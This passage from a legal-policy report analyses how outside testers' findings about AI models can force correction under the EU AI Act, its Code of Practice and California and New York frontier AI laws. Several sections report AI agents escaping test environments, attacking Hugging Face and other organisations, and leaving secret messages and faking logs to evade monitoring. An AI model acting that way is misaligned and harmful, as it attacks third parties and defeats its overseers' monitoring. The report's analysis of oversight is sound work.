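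Signatories also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. This should rule out suing them or closing their accounts. To keep this protection, evaluators must not, among other things, deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone.

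Evaluators must also follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing faults. That procedure cannot let the developer delay publication by more than 30 business days (about six weeks) from the day it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The developer does not have to repair the fault within that period, or reply to the evaluator at all, but it knows that the fault may become public when the period ends.

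The wording protects evaluators the developer has given access to. A volunteer who finds the same fault through an ordinary account has less certain protection, and may have broken the product's terms of use by testing it. This gap is serious because a developer could decline to select its harshest critics as evaluators and keep the option of taking legal action against them.

Signatories must also generally involve outside evaluators before launch. Each signatory prepares a Model Report for the AI Office explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The signatory must include any available reports from those evaluators, subject to confidentiality, and state whether and how their input affected the decision to proceed. This is a duty to explain, but the explanation goes to the regulator. A signatory that used no outside evaluator must justify that too.

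### When new evidence requires a new assessment

The Code's strongest support for findings like sample C is in its rules on reassessment. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Examples include serious incidents, "near misses" in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, and any development that suggests the risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

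Sample C may not count as a near miss, since the testers never intended to build a weapon. But if an earlier assessment concluded that the model could not give serious help, Sample C clearly suggests that the assessment was inaccurate. No harm has to occur before an update is required. Incidents and near misses involving a similar model, even a competitor's, can also be grounds for an update.

An update requires a fresh round of risk assessment, which goes through these steps:

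1. The developer identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. It analyses each risk, using tests and other evidence.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under criteria it has set in advance, with a margin for error.
4. If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It must also restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary".

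Outside evidence can therefore lead to a duty for a signatory to correct a problem before anyone is hurt. No duty under the Digital Services Act links a tester's evidence of a dangerous model to correction as directly.

However, the developer makes the important judgements. It decides whether the evidence gives it reasonable grounds for an update, and it wrote the criteria for acceptable risk. It must finish the update in "a reasonable amount of time", which could mean days for a simple filter or months for a disputed scientific question. The AI Office should receive the new report within five business days of the developer's final approval, but the Code sets no date for that approval.

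When signatories identify risks, they must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel and other bodies the Office has endorsed for this purpose. This requirement does not cover a study by an unknown researcher. A developer might find the study through the literature reviews and web searches the Code suggests, but one that wanted to avoid it could search less thoroughly.

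### The enforcement chain

If a developer does nothing, the authorities decide what happens next. Article 88 gives the Commission the sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the AI Office carries out the enforcement. Italics in the table mark discretionary powers.

| Article | What can happen | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | A downstream provider *may* complain to the AI Office | The complaint alleges a breach of the Act and gives reasons |
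| 90 | The scientific panel *may* send a qualified alert, and the Commission *may* then assess the matter | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or an undeclared model with systemic risk |
| 91 | The Commission *may* request documents and information | It needs them to check compliance |
| 92 | The AI Office *may* evaluate the model itself, and the Commission *may* appoint independent experts to do so | Documents were insufficient, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk |
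| 93 | The Commission *may* request safeguards, or the model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | The Commission *may* fine the developer | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

Once the Commission acts, the developer must supply the information and give access to the model, and it risks a fine if it refuses or gives misleading answers. The Commission may also fine a developer that does not comply with what Article 93 calls a "request" to adopt safeguards or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 per cent.

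The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting information, access or changes. If, during talks about changes, the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and close the matter. This could fix the problem faster than a dispute would, but it also allows the developer and the Commission to decide how to respond to a finding without consulting the person who made it.

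Under Article 93, the Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The text attaches no such condition to restricting or withdrawing a model, although those measures are harsher. The Commission would probably still want an evaluation before taking a popular model off the market, since the developer has a right to be heard and could challenge the decision in court.

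### Who can start the chain

An ordinary researcher has no formal role in this chain. Article 89 gives the right to complain to downstream providers, companies that build an AI model into their own systems. A small firm that used a frontier model in its laboratory software could complain if it learned of the fault in sample C. But it would have to allege a breach of the Act as well as a danger, and it might not want to antagonise a supplier its product depends on. The article also sets no deadline for the AI Office to decide on the complaint.

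Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has since launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. Mätzler lists the complaint tool separately from the downstream channel, so other people can presumably use it. National authorities may also ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own work under the Act. An email or complaint from a researcher can persuade the AI Office to look into an issue, but it does not oblige the Office or the developer to do anything.

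The scientific panel can give a researcher's evidence more weight. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires only that the panel have "reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level before acting. The panel must name the developer's contact point, describe the facts and give its reasons, and it may include information it gathered on its own initiative. It can therefore use a researcher's findings, but the article gives researchers no procedure for submitting them.

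The Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most work at universities, and others come from independent research, civil society or bodies linked to the public sector. They serve in a personal capacity for two years. They may not work for a model developer, and their declarations of interest are public, under the rules described in Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

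A researcher's best informal approach is therefore to write to a panel member who works on the same kind of risk. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from the Future of Life Institute, notes that every EU country has at least one expert on the panel, so a European researcher can usually contact someone from their own country. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The member the researcher contacts would still have to persuade colleagues, because the panel issues alerts as a whole.

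The first message should describe the problem without dangerous detail and ask for a secure way to send the rest. Panel members have signed confidentiality declarations, but a university email account is not a suitable place to send instructions for making a weapon. The AI Office's workshops are another way to meet the people involved. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, for example, sought outside experts on evaluating models with systemic risk.

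This dependence on personal contacts favours established academics over community testers. It also means the panel must separate strong evidence from weak without a common form or published standard for submissions. A simple public form, with a promise that someone on the panel would read each report, would help community testers and the panel, and would require no change to the Act.

### How the Commission has used its powers

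In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the year before the Commission's full powers began. But the panel's members were appointed later than the Commission had planned, so the panel had no members for the first ten months of that year.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its full powers. Mätzler dates them to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

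Two incidents then provided a harder test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. OpenAI filed a serious incident report, although *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that the Act may not have required one. However, OpenAI has signed the Code, which lists serious cybersecurity breaches among reportable harms.

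On 11 September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the Commission's AI Office then took the milder step of sending both companies questions because the documents they had volunteered were, in its judgment, insufficient. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitored the use of their models.

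The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss the incidents and then contributed its own questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the AI Office asked for every instance of a model escaping containment, whether the EU was affected, and what each company had changed in response. The account mentions no qualified alert, so the panel has influenced an investigation without using its most formal power. This may suit researchers, because suggesting a question is easier than securing an alert.

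Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Of its enforcement powers, the Commission has publicly used only the Article 91 power to request information. It has announced no evaluation of its own, no order to change or withdraw a model, and no fine. The civil society groups behind the open letter want it to use the remaining powers if necessary.

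The companies may argue that the Act does not apply. It excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. The Commission's best reply is that Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's "development", a word that would mean little if the duty began only at launch. That reply is stronger if the model being tested was a version of one already on the market than if it was entirely new, although the Code still requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment before they release a new model.

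The scope of the exclusion matters to outside testers because they often examine a model shortly before launch. If the exclusion is broad, the developer could ignore a warning at that stage without breaking Article 55, provided it dealt with the problem before the model went on sale.

The enforcement record so far is little guide to how the Commission would treat an external finding, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these incidents themselves, real organisations had been attacked, and the story was reported worldwide. The testers in sample C would have none of these factors in their favour.

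### The three sample findings

The AI Act applies to the developer of every frontier chatbot in sample A, including Anthropic, if it offers the model in the EU. But wrong answers about voting do not fit the definition of systemic risk well. The Code lists democratic processes and false content as examples of subjects to consider, so a signatory should at least consider them. It could then conclude that the errors are not specific to the most advanced models, because weaker models make them too. A mistaken registration deadline is also not harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that signatories must always assess, because that risk concerns the strategic distortion of people's beliefs.

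Sample B falls mainly under the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. If the seller of the hiring tool built it on another company's general-purpose model, the seller could complain about that model under Article 89, but the academic who discovered the disparity could not.

For sample C, suppose the developer has signed the Code, sells its model in the EU and receives the testers' evidence in March 2027. The first dispute would probably be over what counts as serious help. The developer might say the model only repeated facts from textbooks. The testers can prepare by running an "uplift" study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model. They could use harmless tasks that require similar skills, so nobody comes closer to making a weapon. The Code lists human uplift studies as an evaluation method, so the developer could not easily dismiss the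 approach.

If the evidence holds up, the Code requires the developer to reassess the model and reduce any unacceptable risk. The developer might train the model to refuse more requests, filter its answers, limit certain functions to vetted scientists or withdraw it. It must then send the updated Model Report to the AI Office. The developer does not have to share any of this with the testers, who might at most read a published summary, from which the developer can remove sensitive details.

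A developer that has not signed the Code must still assess and mitigate the risk under Article 55, but it has no agreed procedure for reopening an assessment. The testers' evidence would be just as relevant, but they would find it harder to identify a specific rule that the developer had broken.

Whether or not the developer has signed, the testers should send their evidence to the AI Office and the developer at the same time, so that the developer cannot control whether the regulator learns of the problem. The Act requires the Office to protect confidential information, so the testers can do this without publishing anything dangerous. They could also approach a panel member, since the panel has begun work on biological risk, among other subjects.

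A strong uplift study would give the panel ample reason to suspect a concrete risk. The panel could send an alert, and the AI Office could then question the developer, test the model and ask for stronger safeguards. But the Act sets no deadline for any of these decisions. Unless the Commission asked for a restriction, the developer could keep selling the model while the authorities decided.

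## The EU AI Act and high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems with sensitive uses, including the hiring tool in sample B, which passes fewer women than men. These rules contain the Act's clearest duty to correct. A company with reason to think its system breaks them must immediately fix the system or take it out of use. For hiring tools, this duty starts only on 2 December 2027, and tools already on sale by then may be exempt.

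A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or has a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example. A developer can avoid the duties for high-risk systems by showing that a listed system poses no significant risk, but this exception does not cover systems that profile people, such as tools that score job applicants.

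Samples A and C fall outside these rules. Annex III covers AI intended to influence how people vote, which does not describe a chatbot that gets a registration deadline wrong. The annex does not list models that could help someone make a weapon.

Most of the duties bind the "provider", the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. An employer that uses the system is a "deployer" and has fewer duties.

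### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the Commission interprets each harm. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one.

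| Clause | Harm | The draft's reading |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A person's death, or serious harm to health | Includes an injury that puts someone in hospital, and serious psychological illness |
| (b) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Includes the loss of a power substation that would take years to replace |
| (c) | A breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights | Only significant, large-scale breaches |
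| (d) | Serious harm to property or the environment | Property must become unfit for its purpose, with damage above 5 per cent of its purchase price |

Clause (c) could cover discrimination. It is the only clause without the word "serious", so on a plain reading a developer would have to report even a breach that affected only one job applicant. The Commission's draft limits the clause to breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights). The Commission argues that authorities could otherwise receive many reports that need no action.

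That is a reasonable concern, but clause (c) contains no large-scale test, and a court could disregard one that appears only in guidance. The test also favours developers, because the seller of a hiring tool can find out how many employers use it and how many people it has screened, which an academic usually cannot do.

The draft's first example of a reportable breach is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The developer in sample B could reply that its tool does not exclude women, since 30 per cent of them pass. But EU equality law also prohibits indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. If the tool lowers candidates' scores for career breaks, an employer using it may be breaking that law even though nobody designed it to favour men.

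The developer might also argue that a hiring tool that prefers men has not malfunctioned, because it was trained on a company's past hires and is working as designed. The draft defines a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to achieve the performance stated in the technical documentation. The definition gives some support to this argument, but the draft's recruitment examples suggest the Commission would reject it.

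The harm must also have happened. An academic who tests the tool with invented CVs shows a danger, but the test harms no real applicant. Evidence that an employer used the tool on real applicants would make the case much stronger. The tool doesn't have to make the final decision, because indirect causes count under the draft. One example in the draft is a tool that rejects highly qualified candidates because of their gender, used by an employer who considers only the candidates who pass.

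### Reporting and investigating an incident

The developer must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that checks products on sale) in the country where the incident occurred. Article 73, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the developer to report immediately once it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. A final deadline also runs from the day the developer becomes aware of the incident.

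| Incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident, including most breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The developer's period for reporting a serious incident can also start when the deployer becomes aware of it, so an employer that uses the system and ignores an academic's email about an incident may leave the developer less time to report it.

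Article 73 does not settle whether an outsider's allegation is enough to make a developer aware of a breach. A better reading is that the reporting period starts once the developer has evidence it cannot reasonably dismiss. A developer will prefer to say that it becomes aware only when its own investigation confirms the breach, but it could then postpone the deadline by investigating slowly. Article 73(5) also weakens that argument because it allows an incomplete first report, followed by a full one.

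Sample B might even fall under the two-day deadline, which covers widespread infringements. These are, roughly, breaches of EU law that harm people's collective interests in several member states. Under the European Commission's draft, the breach must also be a serious incident. A biased tool that employers use in several countries could meet both conditions, although the draft's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions, not equality at work.

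After reporting, the developer must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. This duty is stronger than the reporting rule for general-purpose models, which does not require a correction.

The developer must tell the authority before it changes the system in a way that could make the cause harder to establish. The draft lists overwriting training data and modifying log files as examples. A developer that retrained its model after receiving the academic's email, without first telling the authority, could therefore break the law even if the new version treated women fairly.

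The authority must also take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must tell the national bodies that enforce those rights, such as an equality body. Under Article 77, an equality body can then obtain, through the authority, any of the developer's documentation that it needs for its work.

### When a developer must correct its system

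Article 20(1), reproduced in Springlex's *Article 20 Corrective actions and duty of information*, requires providers to act when they "consider or have reason to consider" that a high-risk system does not conform to the Act, even if no incident has occurred. They must immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. They must also tell distributors and, where applicable, the employers or other organisations that use it.

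A credible outside report should be able to give a developer "reason to consider" its system faulty. The phrase would add nothing if it covered only developers that had already concluded this, and the article does not restrict where the reason comes from. No court has ruled on this because the article does not apply yet, but EU product law has long used similar wording for manufacturers of ordinary goods.

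The quality of the report matters a great deal. An anonymous email that calls a hiring tool sexist gives the developer very little to act on. But if a researcher sends 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, with the tool's score for each CV, the developer can run the same test within hours and would find it difficult to claim that it had no reason for concern.

The report must also point to a breach of the Act, and evidence of an unequal result may not be enough. Article 10 requires developers to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. If the developer in sample B never compared results for men and women, the academic's figures strongly suggest a breach. If it did, and has evidence that the gap reflects a qualification the job really requires, it has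 a much better defence. The academic should ask the developer which bias checks it ran, although the developer doesn't have to answer.

Under Article 20(1), a developer must take corrective action if it considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system does not comply with the Act. The article does not explicitly require the developer to assess every report, but a developer that leaves a detailed report unread risks breaking the law, which gives it a strong incentive to examine the evidence.

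Article 20(2), as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, applies when a developer becomes aware that its system presents a risk, including a risk to fundamental rights. The developer must immediately investigate the causes, working with the deployer if the deployer reported the problem, and inform the market surveillance authority of the non-compliance and any correction. The developer may therefore have to report a risk before anyone is hurt. Outside researchers have no role in the investigation and no right to its results.

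### Looking for faults after sale

Article 72 makes it harder for a developer to say that it never saw the evidence. The developer must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data on its system's performance throughout the system's lifetime. The data may come from deployers or "other sources", which is broad enough to include published research. The developer must use the data to check whether the system still complies with the Act, so evidence of bias is relevant.

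The developer writes its own monitoring plan, however, and could define its sources narrowly. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027. The Commission could list outside test reports as a source that every plan should cover, which would make the reports much harder to ignore.

The Act also comes close to requiring a channel for such reports. Article 17 requires a developer's quality management system to include procedures for handling communication with customers and "other interested parties". An academic who has tested the product seems to count as an interested party, but the article does not require the developer to reply.

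### Complaining to the regulator

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The academic or a campaign group can therefore complain without being a customer or having applied for a job through the tool. The right to complain about general-purpose models is much narrower.

The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. If it has sufficient reason to think that the system presents a risk, Article 79 requires it to evaluate whether the system complies. The authority itself judges whether the reason is sufficient.

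If the authority finds a breach, it must order the developer to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the developer fails to do so, the authority must act itself, for instance by banning the system from the national market. Under Article 82, the authority must also require action when a system follows the rules but still endangers fundamental rights. This could help in sample B if the developer had done all its bias checks but the tool still unfairly disadvantaged women.

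The Act does not entitle complainants to a reasoned answer, although national law or the authority's own procedures may. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, a data protection authority must tell complainants about the progress and outcome of their case, and they can go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

The AI Office replaces the national authority if the company that sells the hiring tool also developed the general-purpose model behind it, or if the tool is part of a designated platform such as LinkedIn. The AI Office may use its powers after a complaint under Article 85. If a national authority formally asks it to look into a case, it must say within four months whether it will act and give reasons if it declines. The AI Office does not have to give researchers such a reply, so a researcher who wants an answer could try to persuade a national authority to make the request.

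### Sample finding B in 2028

Suppose an Irish company starts selling a new hiring tool in January 2028, after the Act's duties begin to apply. Employers in France, Germany and Spain use it and share anonymous results for real applicants with an academic. She finds a disparity in them and, on 1 March, sends her figures and method to the developer, the employers and the French authority.

| Date in 2028 | What must happen |
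|---|---|
| From 1 March | If the evidence gives it reason to consider the tool non-compliant, the developer immediately corrects, withdraws or disables it |
| From 1 March | If they have reason to think the tool endangers applicants' rights, the employers tell the developer and the authority, and stop using it |
| 3 March | The developer reports by this date if the disparity is a serious incident and a widespread infringement |
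| 16 March | The developer reports by this date if the disparity is any other serious breach of rights |
| 23 March | The authority takes appropriate measures by this date, if the report reached it on 16 March |
| No deadline; say 1 September | The authority completes its evaluation and orders a correction |
| 22 September | The developer complies with the order by this date at the latest |

An academic may get the fastest result by writing to the employers as well as the developer, because employers have their own duty under Article 26. They also have less reason than the developer to defend the tool, and they could face discrimination claims if they keep using it.

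The developer would probably dispute that the disparity is a breach, and the dates of 3 and 16 March would then have little force until an authority disagreed with it. The developer might still find that the tool marks down career breaks, remove that criterion and tell its customers. A developer that fails to correct a non-compliant system can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, which may include many sellers of hiring software, the limit is the lower figure.

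The academic might never learn any of this. A woman whom an employer rejected based on the tool's output is in a somewhat better position, because Article 86 entitles her to a clear explanation from the employer of the tool's role in the decision. It does not entitle her to a new decision.

### What the 2026 amendments do to sample B today

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Union postponed most of them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review lists employment and credit assessment among the uses affected.

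| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Articles 72, 73, 79 and 85 | Formally since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 20 and the other main duties, for Annex III uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on the market | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

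The incident rules in the first row are weaker than they appear, because they concern high-risk systems and the article that defines those systems does not apply until December 2027. Article 111 also largely exempts the operators of high-risk systems that reach the market before that date, unless the design later changes significantly. If the academic wrote to the developer today, the developer would have no duty under these rules to report or correct the disparity. She could complain to an authority, but it would be hard to identify a rule that the tool had broken.

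The new duties may not apply to some tools even after 2027. The recitals of the Omnibus explain that if a single unit was lawfully on the market before the duties began to apply, the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. A developer could sell the first copy of its tool on 1 December 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without taking on the new duties.

This exemption also gives developers a reason to leave biases in old tools. Rebuilding a tool to remove a bias may count as a significant change in its design, which would end the exemption and bring the tool under the full set of rules. Software companies update their products often, so many tools will probably lose the exemption eventually, but a developer could try to keep it by calling each update minor.

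The European Union justified the delay by citing late technical standards, late preparation by national authorities and higher compliance costs than expected. These are fair reasons to delay detailed rules on testing and paperwork, but weaker reasons to let developers ignore specific evidence of discrimination for another 16 months, because a company can compare pass rates for men and women without a European standard. Lawmakers could have kept a simple duty to investigate such evidence in the meantime.

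The Omnibus removed one obstacle for developers that want to investigate. The new Article 4a allows but does not require them to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

Equality law already applies and mainly binds employers. The academic could send her results to the employers and a national equality body without waiting for the AI Act. The employers could stop using the tool, which may put more pressure on its developer than the Act currently does.

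### The ban on tools that undress people

The same amendments added a ban that took effect much sooner, on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

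Outside findings probably contributed to the ban on AI "nudifier" apps. AI Forensics published its analysis of Grok's images in January 2026, and EU lawmakers adopted the ban by July. But the recitals refer to the spread of these tools without citing a particular study. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, the Irish member of the European Parliament who led Parliament's work on the amendments.

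A developer breaks the ban by selling a tool built to make such images. It also breaks the ban by selling a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks adequate safeguards to prevent this and to "correct observed or reported misuse". A tester who reports a prompt that reliably makes the system undress people in images therefore gives the developer a strong reason to act at once. The recitals mention reporting channels as a possible safeguard, but the ban does not entitle the tester to a reply.

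Many of the Grok images, such as those of people in bikinis, would still be lawful under the ban, because it does not cover partial nudity that leaves intimate parts hidden.

Testers also face a legal risk, because checking whether a system generates child abuse material can mean creating some. The recitals treat red-teaming to check compliance as legitimate, but the exception depends on national law, so testers should get legal advice first.

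Enforcement has barely begun. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU the day after its ban on AI "nudification" took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

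## Frontier AI laws in California and New York

California and New York regulate the most capable AI models mainly by making developers publish their safety plans and follow them. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires a developer to respond to an outsider who reports a dangerous fault. But if an outside finding shows that a developer has broken its own plan or misled the public about it, the state can seek a penalty.

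The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came before New York's RAISE Act. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the act's original text with one that copies most of the California bill's wording. Illinois has its own version, which adds audits.

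### Whom the laws bind

Both laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That is ten times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's law also requires some connection with the state, but it is enough for a model to operate partly there.

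Smaller frontier developers must still report certain serious incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clauses in both laws apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model, fail to report a serious incident and face no fine under those clauses.

### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

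The two laws define catastrophic risk in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
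- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, as well as lawful activity by the federal government.

A critical safety incident is narrower still, because in three of its four forms someone must already have suffered harm.

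| Critical safety incident | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, without permission | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | No, but the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and must not occur in a test designed to provoke it |

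Under the first row, a developer whose model weights were stolen would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt, even if the thief was a foreign government and the model was the most capable in the world. California's lawmakers adopted this narrow rule late in the process. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes amendments that limited incidents largely to those involving actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

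### Deadlines and penalties

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovering it | 72 hours from determining that it occurred, or from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it did |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
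| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for it | The attorney general | The attorney general |

The 24-hour report goes to the police or another suitable authority. The penalties are small for companies of this size. A million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer, far below the Digital Services Act's limit on fines of 6 per cent of revenue.

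Outsiders cannot sue under these provisions. In California, only the attorney general can bring penalty cases, and New York's law states that it creates no private right of action. New York's new office can impose some penalties itself, but only for failures such as a large developer not registering its ownership and contact details with the office.

### What starts the clock

California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, but SB 53 does not define that word. A developer could argue that it discovers an incident only when its own investigation confirms it, and could make the same argument about becoming aware of an incident under the AI Act.

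A court should probably reject that argument where the outsider's evidence is convincing. The California Legislature instructed courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and described timely reporting as essential in its findings. The law also lets a developer amend its first report. But no court has yet interpreted the word, and a developer risks little by relying on the narrow reading.

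New York's wording is better for outsiders. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the 72-hour period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The second trigger depends on what the facts would support, regardless of who supplies them, so a developer cannot avoid it by declining to reach a conclusion.

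Suppose a criminal makes a chemical weapon with expert-level help from a chatbot, and the weapon seriously injures 60 people. A journalist obtains the chat records and sends them to the developer at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027. The developer can check the records against its own logs.

| Reading of the law | Report due |
|---|---|
| New York, if the records support a reasonable belief | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March |
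| California, if reading the records counts as discovery | 16 March |
| California, if discovery means confirmation and the developer takes three weeks to confirm | 6 April |

In either state, if the developer also finds that the criminal still has some of the weapon, it must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours.

New York's trigger still requires the developer to "learn" the facts, and a company might say it did not learn them if nobody opened the message. Anyone reporting an incident should therefore state the important facts in the first few lines, send them to a named person as well as a general inbox, and keep proof of delivery.

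An outsider's report can trigger the developer's reporting deadline in New York, and probably in California, but only if it concerns a critical safety incident. Overwhelming evidence that a model could soon cause a disaster does not trigger either deadline. Even the 24-hour rule applies only when an incident already exists and poses a further danger.

### The Hugging Face attack

SB 53 had its first serious test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told state lawmakers on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

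Snow's conclusion is easy to accept for the three kinds of incident that require harm, because no injuries were reported and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. It is more debatable for deception. Mission Local reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This looks like an attempt to evade the developer's monitoring. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time, but SB 53 excludes only tests designed to provoke deception.

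The dispute would then be over whether the agents' behaviour demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A swarm of agents hiding its activity while attacking another company is at least some evidence of such a risk. The office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which is true but does not explain why this incident was not reportable.

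Outsiders had little chance of changing the result. Hugging Face could have given the office strong evidence of the break-in, but harm to another company's computers does not alone make an incident reportable under SB 53. Mission Local also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident that SB 53 did not cover either. METR's investigation depended on OpenAI's permission, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

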